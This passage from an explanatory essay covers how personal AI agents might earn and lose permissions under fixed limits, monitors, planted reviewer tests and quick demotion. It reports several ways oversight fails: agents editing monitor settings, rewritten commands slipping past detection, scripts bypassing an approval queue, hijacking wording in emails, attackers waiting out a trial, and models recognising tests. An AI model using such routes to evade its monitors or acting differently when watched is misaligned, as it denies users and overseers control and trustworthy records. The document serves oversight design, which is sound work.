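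Waymo would be slow to regain freeway access through ordinary driving alone. If a car met a closure once in every 100,000 freeway miles, handling 59 closures without error would take 5.9 million miles. Waymo could set up that many closures on a test track far sooner, varying the signs, barriers and police cars. It should also show that it has fixed the cause, because this was its second nationwide freeway pause of 2026.

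An earlier California case suggests how regulators might decide. In October 2023, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a Waymo competitor, and set no end date. To get the permits back, Cruise had to satisfy the department that it had met its requirements. The permits would not return automatically after a set time or a set number of miles without incident.

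### What a regulator has that a single user lacks

The most obvious difference is that Nolla could treat 500 patients in 12 weeks, while one person would take years to make 500 purchases through an agent. Physicians also judge Nolla's prescriptions. A user who asks an agent to fill in a tax form may be the only person who checks the form, and may have asked for help because they don't understand it.

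Regulators can also combine reports from many people. One patient with an unusual rash may blame a new soap, but ten similar reports to the state would suggest a problem with the treatment. Nolla and Doctronic must send the state monthly reports, and Doctronic's must include complaints and how often physicians agree with the AI. Users of a personal agent may hear about other people's bad experiences in the news or on social media, but they can't tell how common these are without knowing how many actions the agent took in total.

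A regulator can also demand information. In the Cruise case, the Department of Motor Vehicles learned from another agency about footage of a car dragging a pedestrian, and asked for it. The department said Cruise had at first withheld the footage, which Cruise disputed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which sets the terms of Nolla's pilot, allows the company to share patient data with the state and with auditors the office has vetted. It also requires Nolla to submit its terms of service for review, and those terms can't exclude its liability for medical harm. Someone deciding whether to let an agent send email can ask the provider how often the agent copies in the wrong person, but can't make the provider answer.

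## A limit that good performance cannot move

Nolla's system in Utah can prescribe only treatments from a pre-approved list. Good results reduce how often physicians check its work, but they don't lengthen the list. A personal agent's powers can have a similar upper limit that good performance cannot raise. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposed one for agents that change after their users have given them permission.

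Three months after a trial, an agent may have a new model, a collection of saved notes and a web browser, and still be running under the original permission. Zhang and Zhang ask three questions about such an agent:

1. Has the agent or its task changed in a way that matters for this permission?
2. If the permission is still valid, what may the agent do now?
3. What may it never do, whatever the evidence?

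A good record helps determine what the agent may do now. It can't show that the agent is still the one the user tested, and Zhang and Zhang argue that an agent's record should have no effect on the upper limit on its permissions.

### How the limit works

In this model, the user fixes three things when granting permission: the upper limit, B, which is the set of effects the agent may ever have under this permission; a smaller set of powers for the agent to start with; and a list of changes after which the permission can remain valid. Separate software, called a monitor, checks every action.

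The agent's active powers can vary as it works, but the monitor always calculates them in the same way:

active powers = proposed powers ∩ B

The symbol ∩ means that only powers in both sets count. Suppose B contains reading mail, writing drafts and sending to known contacts, and the agent starts with reading and drafting. After a run of good drafts, the software proposes letting the agent read, draft and send to anyone. The agent gets only reading, drafting and sending to known contacts, because B doesn't include sending to anyone else. The user has to issue a new permission before the agent can send mail to strangers.

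An agent's powers can shrink at any time without evidence, but they can grow only if the evidence meets a condition the user set beforehand. Swapping one power for another counts as growth. Zhang and Zhang also recommend that unused powers lapse. Otherwise, an agent would keep every power it had earned, and its active powers would gradually rise to B and stay there.

If the agent changes in a way that isn't on the user's list, the monitor suspends the whole permission. It does so even if the agent still requests only things within B, because the user never agreed to give those powers to the changed agent.

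The proof that an agent can't exceed B takes one line, in which ⊆ means "is contained in":

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active powers ⊆ B

It depends on four assumptions:

- The monitor checks every action that could have a protected effect.
- The request that the monitor sees covers everything the action will really do.
- A subagent, to which the agent hands part of a task, never gets powers outside the user's limit.
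- The agent cannot alter the monitor.

The assumption about requests is easy to break by accident. Suppose an agent may save attachments to a folder, and a software update starts syncing that folder to a shared drive. The monitor still allows a request to save a file, but saving the file now also shares it with other people, so B no longer protects the user, however carefully they chose it.

Taneja and Weber acknowledge that their own software is far from meeting these conditions. It runs on the same computer as the agent, so an agent that can run commands could edit the configuration that switches the software on. It also checks each command separately. When they rewrote risky commands in 59 equivalent ways, the software detected 75% of the rewritten versions, but none of the three that downloaded a program in one step and ran it in another.

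Even if all four assumptions hold, the proof covers only single effects, so an agent that may read bank mail and reply to known contacts could still put an account number in a reply. The proof also doesn't show that the user would want a given action, since the limit allows a rude reply to a known contact.

### Evidence that the agent can produce itself

Many promotion schemes start with close supervision and end with none. Zhang and Zhang accept gradual promotion but object to letting good conduct remove the last limit. Test results and task histories often come from the same sessions that benefit from a promotion. An attacker who controlled the agent could make it behave well until it reached the highest stage, so against that attacker the scheme protects the user only as well as its highest stage does.

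The lower stages still reduce the damage from honest mistakes. But a lower stage is also a security limit only if promotion out of it depends on something the agent can't produce, such as a test run by an independent evaluator or a new approval from a person who still reads the prompts.

The software can't change the limit, but the user can later issue a new permission with a larger B, and will be tempted to if the agent has a good record. If the agent can ask for a larger B in the middle of a task, the request becomes one more prompt for a tired person to approve. A user could avoid that by changing B only on a settings page the agent can't open, when no task is waiting.

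Zhang and Zhang give no method for choosing B. If B is too large, it protects very little, and if it is too small, it keeps interrupting useful work. They haven't yet tested their scheme, so nobody knows how often it would suspend an agent after a harmless change.

### When the agent is no longer the one the user tested

Zhang and Zhang sort the changes that can make a permission outdated into six overlapping classes. The examples below apply these classes to an agent that has written a series of good drafts under review.

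| Class of change | Example | What the old record still shows |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | The provider switches the model, or the agent saves a new working rule | Something, but less than before |
| Capability | The agent gains a web browser | How it drafts without the browser |
| Delegation | A subagent takes over invitations | Nothing about the subagent |
| Task or phase | The agent moves from drafting to sending | How well it words replies |
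| Trust context | Text from a stranger's email ends up in the agent's saved notes | How it behaved before it had the note |
| Enforcement | An update removes the approval prompt | How the agent and its reviewer did together |

A new model may be better on average and still fail where the old one succeeded. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge search results, and reports that updated versions of Google's Gemini Flash got between 2.3% and 11.5% of cases wrong that the previous version had got right. If drafting were similar, a user who reran 59 good drafts after an update would expect between one and seven to come out wrong. The user couldn't easily tell which to recheck, because *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single measure that identified such cases across different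 tasks.

The change may also be one of the unannounced updates that Bhardwaj warned about. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small trial in which code from one Claude model passed every test one day and failed a safety check the next, with no new version announced. A single failure could be chance, but a monitor can't suspend a permission in response to an unannounced update.

*Recursive Governance* (2026), a design for organisations, suspends an agent whenever its model changes, until the agent passes its tests again. This rule would be hard on a personal user. An agent that writes one reply a day will never complete 59 clean runs on one model if the provider updates the model every month.

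Giving the old record partial credit would be more practical, but the credit is smaller than one might hope. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out the worst case for a new system when the old one's failure rate *p* is known and the user has confidence *c* that the new one is no worse:

expected failure rate ≤ 1 − *c*(1 − *p*)

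With an old failure rate of 2% and 90% confidence that the new model is no worse, the limit is 11.8%. Ten percentage points of that come from the 10% chance that the new model is worse, because the formula allows for a worse model to fail every time. A few runs with the new model would rule that out.

Those runs can mislead too, even if the new model is certain to be at least as good as the old one. Suppose the old agent had an 80% chance of being one that fails 1% of the time and a 20% chance of being one that fails half the time. The update doesn't change a good agent, but it cuts a bad agent's failure rate to 10%. After ten clean runs, someone who applied the old beliefs to the new agent would expect a failure rate of 1.0%, but the correct figure is 1.8%. Ten runs would almost certainly expose an agent that fails half the time, but they would often miss one that fails 10% of the time.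 Littlewood and colleagues therefore warn against using an old system's record directly as the prior for its replacement.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculated how many summer scenarios a driverless car's winter record could replace. Given 90% confidence that summer driving was no more dangerous than winter driving, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replaced about 120 summer ones. The result depends on the beliefs they assumed, and their method doesn't yet cover changes to the software itself. It therefore fits an agent whose user's mail has changed, perhaps because of a new job, better than an agent with a new model.

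A new model may also inherit the old one's habits. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) swapped models partway through series of linked tasks such as shopping and travel planning. When a larger model took over from a smaller one, it completed 23.7% of the remaining tasks when given the smaller model's full history and 29.9% when given a summary of it. It did better still when it had handled the earlier tasks itself. The provider's tests of the new model may therefore not predict how it will behave with a user's old history. A summary passes on fewer bad habits, but it may also drop the user's instructions, as Summer Yue found.

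New memory can make an agent less safe even when its model stays the same. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents save lessons from harmless tasks and then asked them to do harmful ones. All seven models they tested complied more often with the lessons in memory. On a set of web tasks, GPT-4o's compliance rate rose from 37% to 51%. Adding the same amount of ordinary text raised it only to 38%, so the content of the lessons caused the increase. Most of the lessons were about how to complete tasks, and hardly any were about when to stop.

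These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less affected. But the result is a problem for anyone who promotes an agent based on its record, because the successful runs that justify the promotion may also make the agent less likely to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that saved examples of refusals helped, although the agents then also refused some harmless requests.

**A new tool** doesn't weaken the agent's record as evidence about work that doesn't use it. The good drafts the agent wrote without a browser are still evidence about how it drafts without one, but they aren't evidence about whether it will leak information through the browser. The user can keep the old permission and leave the browser disabled until there is some evidence about it. Watching the list of tools won't reveal every change, because a tool can keep its name while the service behind it changes.

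An agent that moves from drafting to sending may keep the same model, memory and tools, but a mistake now reaches someone else. Its drafts are evidence of how well it writes, but not of how well it would make the other decisions that sending involves, so the user should treat sending as a new action class and start a new record.

### Why an attacker makes the usual failure rate irrelevant

A failure rate is an average over the messages a user normally gets. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sets out the calculation, which for an email agent would be:

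failure rate = sum over all kinds of message of (share of mail × chance of failure)

An attacker deliberately changes the share of each kind of message the agent receives. If one ordinary message in 10,000 has wording that hijacks the agent, the agent fails this way 0.01% of the time, and there is a 90% chance that a test with 1,000 ordinary messages won't expose the problem. An attacker who finds that wording will send only messages that contain it, and the agent will fail every time.

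Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing them would hardly improve reliability, since most users would never meet one. But an attacker who knows about such a fault can trigger it deliberately. Zhao therefore treats security as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

Testing with attacks is better than testing with ordinary mail, but it doesn't remove the problem. If 720 attacks all fail, as they did against each model in one test of Claude Code, the test still can't rule out a success rate high enough to give another 720 attempts a 95% chance of at least one success. An attacker can also learn from each failure, and a test with a fixed set of messages doesn't account for that.

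An attacker could also leave the agent alone until it passes the trial and interfere afterwards. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite test can rule this out, because the agent behaves during the test exactly as it would with no attacker. If the agent fails 1% of the time when left alone and 50% of the time under attack, the attack adds an average of 49 failures to the first 100 actions after promotion. A longer trial changes how many agents get promoted, but it doesn't change this average for those that are.

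The proof assumes that the attacker can tell when the trial is over, still has access afterwards, and faces no further checks. The first two assumptions are plausible for email. An attacker could guess that nobody is reviewing the replies if they start arriving within seconds at three in the morning, and anyone can write to a mailbox.

Further checks help. Singh proved that a monitor which keeps counting failures, and permanently revokes the permission when there are too many, limits the total damage even if the attacker knows how it works. The limit is loose over short periods. With an expected failure rate of 5% and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the formula allows up to about 26 extra failures in 100 actions, but only about 292 in 10,000. The monitor can also count only the failures that are detected, and it can't undo those that happened before the alarm.

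Even without an attacker, a model may behave differently in a test than in real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six open-weight models all had internal activity that distinguished test prompts from real ones, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which the effect of recognising a test varied in size and direction from model to model, with little or no effect in some. A model would probably find a trial on real mail harder to recognise as a test than one on invented messages.

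### Action classes that can never be promoted

Taneja and Weber's trust ledger already has a fixed upper limit. Each of its 33 action classes has a severity rank, and the 13 classes ranked 75 or higher always need a person's approval. They include running downloaded code, deleting data, changing who has access to a system, releasing software to live users and making a final click that can't be undone. Taneja and Weber require approval for these actions because a clean record can't make their effects reversible.

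In the ledger's formula, the number of clean runs needed for promotion grows as the tolerated failure rate falls, and no number is enough when the tolerance is zero. Taneja and Weber set the tolerance to zero for these 13 classes, and that choice rules out promotion. A user could reasonably tolerate some risk of failure and allow promotion for an irreversible action that does little harm, such as sending a thank-you note.

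The 13 classes don't match irreversibility very well either. Someone who removes the protection from a code branch can put it back in a minute. The software also classed deleting a build folder as destructive, although Taneja and Weber acknowledge that nothing unrecoverable was lost.

Some of the classes have a better justification. An agent that can change access rights or passwords may be able to remove the checks on everything else it does, however many good drafts it has written. Zhang and Zhang's proof fails if the agent can alter the monitor, so they would require any such change to go through a route outside the agent's powers.

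The rule also caused few interruptions in Taneja and Weber's own trial. An agent installed 53 add-ons chosen because their instructions included one of these actions. It attempted such an action in 23 cases, and the software stopped it every time. Only 25 of the 170 interruptions were for classes that can never be promoted, or about one for every two add-ons. Most people would put up with that, though someone whose job is releasing software would be interrupted far more often.

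### Delegating irreversible actions within bounds

People often delegate irreversible actions to others. An assistant books non-refundable flights, an accountant files a tax return, and a surgeon operates on a patient who has never seen the surgeon's record. If irreversibility alone were a reason to refuse to delegate, none of this would be acceptable.

However, people rarely delegate because of a good record alone. The accountant has a qualification and probably liability insurance, and can lose both clients and a licence. The assistant's company card has a spending limit, and a large transfer may need two signatures. An agent has no licence to lose, and a stranger can sometimes take complete control of it with a message. Fraudsters fool human assistants too, but a trick that works on one copy of an agent may work on thousands of others the same day. The comparison with people therefore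 supports delegating within limits but gives little reason to remove those limits.

A cap is the simplest bound. If an agent can spend at most $20 at a time and make five payments a month, the user can't lose more than $100 a month in payments, even if every one is wrong. Both limits are needed, because without the second, 50 payments of $20 would come to $1,000. Zhang and Zhang's permissions can include a budget for the number of actions, and a bank or payment service could enforce both limits outside the agent's reach. Caps don't work when a single action does all the harm. An agent limited to one message a day can still send the user's home address to the wrong person.

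A delay makes an irreversible action reversible for a while. If the mail program holds each message for an hour, the user can cancel it in that time, but every bad message still goes out if the user never opens the queue. A delay also suits some tasks better than others, since an hour's wait matters little for an invoice but a lot for a message saying the user is running late.

Insurance pays for a loss after it has happened. If 1% of an agent's payments go wrong and each failure costs $400, the average loss is $4 per payment, so an insurer has to charge at least that much to stay in business. The user still pays for the failures, but in small, predictable amounts instead of one large one. The insurer needs to know the failure rate to set a price, and can estimate it from many customers. A payout can replace a wasted plane ticket, but it can't undo some other failures, such as revealing the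 user's diagnosis to a stranger.

These bounds cover many of the irreversible actions a personal agent would take. A user could sensibly let an agent with a cap and a decent record buy a $15 non-refundable train ticket without asking. Wiping the only backup of the family photos is different, because one failure loses all the photos and no payment can bring them back. The same goes for giving out the password to the user's main email account, which can unlock most of their other accounts. A user has good reason to leave such actions out of B and do them by hand in the rare cases when they are necessary.

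## Building promotion and demotion into a product

Software can still raise and lower an agent's permissions within a fixed upper limit as the agent's record changes. Weber and Taneja, who proposed the trust ledger, published a design for this in June 2026. *The Digital Apprentice* describes an agent that learns how one professional works and gains autonomy skill by skill.

### How the Digital Apprentice earns autonomy

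| Stage | What the agent does | What the person does | Nearest stage here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe-only | Watches the professional's conversations and produces nothing | Works as usual and guides the agent | Read-only |
| Sandbox | Writes drafts in isolation | Reviews every draft | Draft-only |
| Draft | Produces work meant for real use | Approves each piece before it takes effect | Confirm-each |
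| Autonomous | Does the work under continuous monitoring | Steps in for exceptions | Act unattended |

A person lets the agent start drafting after it has watched a set number of sessions. Later promotions depend on the correction rate, which the software calculates over a fixed number of consecutive outputs, called a window:

correction rate = outputs that a person corrected / all outputs in the window

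The agent moves up a stage only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
2. The correction rate is at or below a pass mark.
3. If the system has a validated quality scorer, a set share of the outputs scores high enough.
4. A person authorises the promotion, and the software records it.

The software automatically moves a skill down a stage when the correction rate passes a limit, or when requests look too different from those the agent has handled before. To regain the stage, the agent must meet all the conditions again, including getting a new authorisation.

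The design has no stage for acting within limits. An agent goes from having every output approved to working alone, so the last promotion carries nearly all the risk.

### Why a perfect agent would fail the test

An agent that needed no corrections from the start could never be promoted, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. An agent that rarely needs correcting also has trouble. Weber and Taneja don't fix the window size or the pass mark, so suppose that a window has 20 outputs and the pass mark allows one correction. For an agent whose underlying rate is steady, the chance of meeting the first two conditions at any one check would be:

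| Long-run correction rate | Chance of passing one check |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 2% | 24% |
| 5% | 33% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 20% | 7% |

An agent that needs correcting 10% of the time is more likely to pass than one that needs correcting 2% of the time. It is also checked again in each new window, so after three checks it has a 61% chance of having passed at least once. Once it passes, only the quality scorer, if there is one, and the person who authorises promotions can block its promotion.

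The first condition makes some sense for an agent that starts badly and learns, since a falling failure rate suggests the corrections are working. But it should not apply to an agent whose rate is already low. A better rule would drop the comparison with earlier windows and require the upper bound on the failure rate to be low enough.

A falling correction rate can also mean that a tired reviewer is missing more errors, as in the complacency experiments. An agent that has not improved could then meet both conditions for promotion. Weber and Taneja recognise this problem and recommend planting occasional errors to check that reviewers are paying attention. However, promotion doesn't depend on the reviewer passing those checks, and it should.

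The demotion rule has a related weakness, because the person sees few of the agent's outputs once it works alone. If they look at one in ten, an agent that fails 10% of the time will have a recorded correction rate of about 1%. The software would need to divide corrections by the number of outputs the person read.

The pilot didn't test any of these rules. A Qwen model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, drawing on one professional's openly available material, and a Gemma model scored the answers for six qualities. The average score was 0.717 with plain retrieval and 0.957 after the software had turned the material into guidance on the professional's methods. When the questions moved to a new topic, the average fell to 0.930, then returned to 0.957 with a different way of generating answers. Gemma scored the text before a person checked it. Nobody promoted an agent and watched what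 it did next, so the pilot can't show whether the promotions would be safe.

### What other designs count

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a pattern for companies that run agents on Amazon's cloud. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, from November 2026, ties an agent's authority to evidence that still applies in the agent's current circumstances. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, propose monitoring the reviewer as well as the agent in software that turns repeated tasks into scripts. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, examines a practitioner article by Bala Priya C that has a simpler rule, which promotes a type of action once people approve about 95% of the agent's proposals unchanged.

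| Design | What one record covers | Evidence | Who approves a promotion | What triggers a demotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Apprentice | One skill | Corrections, and quality scores if available | A person | Too many corrections, or unfamiliar requests |
| AWS pattern | The whole agent | A score over the last 50 actions | The software | A low score, a safety failure or a detected injection |
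| Assurance-conditioned authorisation | Each claim that supports the agent's authority | Tests and monitoring that still apply | The software, under a set policy and ceiling | Evidence that no longer applies |
| Reviewer monitoring | One reviewer and one kind of task | Speed, rejections and use of the evidence, plus tests of each script | A person | Sustained inattention, which suspends automatic admission of new scripts |
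| The 95% rule | One action class | Share of proposals approved unchanged | The team | No fixed trigger, though Jarmak would reopen the decision after a change of model or prompt |

A single track record for the whole agent is a poor fit for personal use. If 48 of the last 50 actions were emails and two were payments, whether the agent could pay without asking would depend mostly on how it handled email. Even 50 actions without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

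AWS also averages unlike measures into one score. Accuracy makes up 25% of it, and the rest covers safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency. Full access requires a score of 96. An agent that got 15% of its tasks wrong but had perfect marks for everything else would score 96.25. If those other marks stayed perfect, it would keep full access until its accuracy fell to about 64%, because demotion happens at a score of 91. A separate minimum for safety prevents an agent from making up for dangerous conduct with good marks elsewhere, but a polite reply with the wrong date would probably count against accuracy only.

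The five-point gap between the promotion and demotion thresholds is worth copying because it stops an agent near the boundary from moving up and down every day. The rule that one unauthorised action in a hostile test blocks the release of a new version is also worth copying. AWS reports no results from using the pattern.

Assurance-conditioned authorisation addresses cases where the agent stays the same but its surroundings change. In a trading prototype, tests from a normal market supported live orders of up to $10,000. When the market entered a state those tests hadn't covered, the software cut the limit to $1,000 and withdrew live trading. It restored the old permissions when the market returned to normal. Software could adjust a personal agent's permissions in the same way when the user changes jobs and starts getting a different kind of mail.

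The prototype also showed that how much an agent may do depends on the chosen policy as well as the evidence. After the same change in the market, a cautious policy allowed $1,000 orders but no live trading, while a more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000. All 48 tests used prepared scenarios and a simulated broker. They covered cutting and restoring authority, but not gradual promotion.

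Weber and Taneja monitor reviewers for approvals within seconds, unopened evidence, and a quarter without rejections. Together these are good grounds for suspicion, but a quarter without rejections means little for rare actions. If an agent fails 1% of the time and makes six payments in a quarter, there is a 94% chance that the reviewer had nothing to reject. With 195 emails, the chance is only 14%. A reviewer may also need only a few seconds to read a short reply. Weber and Taneja's experiments measured whether agents gave consistent answers and did not test these signs of inattention.

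Jarmak points out that the article behind the 95% rule gives no measurements to support the figure. The percentage also means little without the number of trials. One failure in 20 trials and five in 100 both give a 95% success rate, but the upper bound on the failure rate is 21.6% in the first case and 10.2% in the second. Jarmak would also count proposals that people rejected or let time out, and link later failures to the original approval. If unchanged approvals and reversals both rise, reviewers may be missing more problems.

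*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system of agents for scientific computing. Its developers have so far declined to promote any class of action to the top level, "autopilot". The agent may edit files in the user's project without asking, but it must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory, because such a change could alter its own permissions.

### Recording what happened after an approval

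A personal agent should keep a record for each action class, with separate counts for proposals that the user accepted unchanged, edited, rejected, ignored or later regretted. Before counting an edit as a failure, the software should check whether it corrected an error that would otherwise have gone out, such as changing Tuesday to Thursday, or was a matter of taste, such as changing "Hi" to "Hello". It could ask the user to choose between the two with a single tap.

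People notice some errors only later, so an action should stay provisional for a while. At the end of Yan's experiment, participants reviewed a list of the actions that had gone ahead and marked each one "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". A weekly version of this review would catch some mistakes that people had approved. The "Not sure" option is useful because counting those actions as successes would inflate the record.

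The software also has to check the details of an action. On database questions designed to confuse it, the system in *Making Agents More Consistent* gave 13 wrong answers. In nine of them, it picked the right procedure but filled in the wrong value. A check that compared only the steps taken could not have detected 11 of the 13 errors. Similarly, if a log records only that the agent paid the electricity bill as usual, the software can't detect a payment of ten times the right amount.

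Taneja and Weber have built a ledger with a record for each class, but nobody has shown that adding edits and late reversals to it makes promotions safer.

### Planting errors to measure attention

A planted test request is a deliberately wrong proposal that the software mixes in with the real ones. If the user approves it, the software blocks the action and explains what was wrong. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends such tests for people who approve agents' actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats failure to catch the planted errors as direct evidence that a person's judgement has got worse.

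It takes several tests to measure a catch rate. If a user catches every planted error, the lowest catch rate consistent with that at 95% confidence is:

| Planted errors, all caught | Lowest catch rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 14 | 81% |

One miss makes a large difference. Fourteen out of 15 leaves a lower bound of about 72%.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study with further evidence that people misjudge their own oversight. Its 36 participants supervised a coding agent and were confident while missing defects, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

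The errors must be ones the user would clearly call wrong. When reviewers labelled the risk of 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A wrong invoice total is therefore a better test than a tactless sentence. The errors shouldn't be too obvious, though, or the user will catch them and still miss the agent's real mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests replaying near misses from past work. Reviewers with plenty of time first decide the right answer for each one, and other reviewers are then tested on it under their normal workload.

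Planted errors should not count against the agent. AWS likewise leaves its planted cases out of the live score, though those cases test whether the agent behaves as expected, not whether the reviewer is paying attention. Anthropic's experiment with hired testers showed that a planted command can reveal inattention, but it used only one per session and doesn't show whether regular tests would keep people attentive for months or merely annoy them.

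### Limits that hold while the record is wrong

An undo window, like the hold on outgoing email described earlier, can make an agent's record look better than it is. Cancelled messages count as failures, but the user may leave a message uncancelled simply because they never saw it. The software should therefore record whether the user opened the queue, and count uncancelled messages as successes only if somebody looked at them. Otherwise, every message sent while the user was on holiday would count as a success.

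Caps limit the damage from mistakes that get through. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage cloud systems, limits how much each agent can spend and how many changes it can make in a period. Each approval also covers only one exact action and expires. If the agent changes the recipient or the amount after approval, it has to ask again.

The trading prototype tested a related form of expiry. The software authorised an order, then cut the agent's authority before the order went through. The local gateway rejected the old authorisation, and nothing reached the simulated broker. This doesn't prove that a real shop or bank would reject an order already on its way.

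Standing permissions should expire too. An expiry date only roughly indicates when the evidence is out of date, but it gives the user a regular occasion to look at the record. If the user doesn't renew a permission, the agent should go back to asking.

None of this works if the agent can carry on when a check breaks. Jarmak built a queue to hold actions for human approval and later found ways around it, including scripts that went ahead when a required component was missing. A user can run a simple test for this problem by switching off the phone that receives approval requests, asking the agent to send a harmless message, and confirming that the agent holds it.

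### Why demotion should be faster

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, requires at least three working cycles before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third. Any team member can demote the agent without formal approval. Demotion is immediate after a critical error or when the team no longer has enough capacity to check the work. The capacity trigger would also suit a personal agent whose user expects a busy month and will have less time to check its work.

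The difference in speed reflects the cost of each mistake. If regaining a permission takes 74 reviewed replies, at the earlier figure of $0.25 per review, an unnecessary demotion costs about $18.50. If the agent sends 65 replies a month and each bad reply costs $5, failing to demote an agent with a 10% failure rate costs about $32.50 a month. That second cost is far higher if one of the failures sends a private document to the wrong person.

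Switching to a new model is a good reason to demote an agent before anything goes wrong. For coding agents, *Soei* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed set of tests and withdrawing autonomy for a task class if the results get worse. A personal agent could be tested on old emails in the same way, though it would need the user's permission to keep them.

The trading prototype shows that software can cut authority automatically, and Singh's proof supports revoking permission after too many failures. Whether quick demotion works for consumers depends on how they respond to it. Users who lose a useful permission every time the agent makes a small mistake may stop reporting mistakes.

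The settings page should also explain what the record leaves out. For a mail agent, it might read: "74 replies about meeting times, all to people you know. This record does not cover attachments, new contacts or messages written to trick the agent. The agent's model has changed once since you began." A person can read that in ten seconds, and it is much harder to misread than a "trusted" badge. Its effect on users' decisions still needs to be tested.

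### A full example with email and payments

A user's agent writes 15 routine replies a week, mostly about meeting times, and makes two payments a month. The user will tolerate a 5% failure rate in the replies.

If the user catches every bad draft, 59 clean replies are enough, which take about four weeks to collect. If the user catches only 80% of bad draft replies, 74 are needed, which take about five weeks. During those five weeks, the software also plants 14 errors, about three a week, to check that the catch rate is at least 80%. The record and the planted tests each carry a 5% risk of error, so the combined confidence is at least 90%.

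| Email stage | Entry condition | Limit | Demotion trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The user needs summaries and accepts the risk of a leak | View-only access to one mailbox | The agent obeys an instruction hidden in a test email, so the user disconnects it |
| Draft-only | A shadow run on the whole inbox includes no attempt to send or delete | The user sends each reply from the mail program | Any attempt to send |
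| Confirm-each | A test message waits for approval, even with the phone off | Each approval covers one exact message and lapses after a day | A message goes out unapproved or altered |
| Act within limits | 74 clean replies and 14 planted errors caught, after which the user turns on the setting | Meeting times only, known contacts, no attachments or private details, five a day, a ten-minute hold | One wrong recipient or disclosure, two smaller failures in a monthly sample of 20, or a new model |
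| Act unattended | None | Outside the fixed upper limit | Not applicable |

The early conditions require few trials because the user still sees every message before it goes out. They test whether the controls work and whether the agent respects them. The condition for acting within limits must be much stricter because that promotion removes the user's check.

This rule holds back some good agents. An agent that fails 2% of the time has only about a 30% chance of reaching 74 replies without a recorded failure. After one failure, the user keeps counting to 117 replies in total, which takes about eight weeks. A user who finds that too slow could use the sequential test described earlier, which allows for occasional failures from the start.

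After the promotion, the user reads a random 20 of about 65 replies each month. If the user notices every failure in the sample, the two-failure trigger has a 61% chance of catching an agent with a 10% failure rate in the first month and an 85% chance within two months. It wrongly demotes an agent with a 2% failure rate in about one month in 17. A wrong recipient or a disclosure leads to immediate demotion, because either shows that a limit has failed.

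The permission expires after three months. By then the user has read 60 more replies and can renew it if at most one was bad. The whole record still rules out a failure rate above 5% in that case. An agent that fails 2% of the time would qualify for renewal about two times in three. After a switch to a new model, the agent goes back to confirm-each until the user has approved 20 replies. This shorter trial relies partly on the old record, since 20 clean replies alone rule out only failure rates above 13.9%.

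Approving everything takes about 32 minutes a month and reading the sample takes ten, so the user saves only about 22 minutes. Someone with ten times as much routine mail would save several hours a month and could finish the trial in days.

Evidence from payments builds up far too slowly for this. At two payments a month, 59 clean ones would take about 30 months, and the 191 needed for the earlier $20 break-even figure would take about eight years. The agent's model will probably have changed many times by then.

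| Payment stage | Entry condition | Limit | Demotion trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | A particular job needs the statements | View-only access to one account | The job ends, or the agent tries to send account details elsewhere |
| Draft-only | The agent correctly rebuilds ten past purchases without paying | No saved card, and no signed-in shop that has one | It tries to pay |
| Confirm-each | A test purchase of a dollar or two stops for approval | One basket at one price, with an approval that lapses after 15 minutes | A charge differs from what the user approved |
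| Act within limits | The provider publishes results for similar purchases, and the user can afford to lose the full cap | Named shops, $20 a payment, two payments a month, renewal every three months | Any wrong purchase or unexplained charge |
| Act unattended | None | Outside the fixed upper limit | Not applicable |

Suppose the provider's results suggest a 2% failure rate. With the $20 cap, an unreviewed payment has an expected loss of up to $0.40, and the user can't lose more than $40 in a month. Reviewing a payment costs $0.25 and, if it catches 80% of failures, prevents up to $0.32 of that loss. Review is therefore still slightly worthwhile when a failure costs the full $20, and clearly worthwhile for larger payments.

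This user should probably stay at confirm-each. Approving two payments takes a minute a month, so promotion would save almost no time. The same is true of other rare actions, because the agent builds a record slowly when there are few of them, but the user also spends little time approving them. An exception might be a bill that arrives while the user is travelling. The cap could cover that without requiring anyone to treat a few good payments as proof that the agent is reliable.

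### Who gains from promotion, and who sees the record

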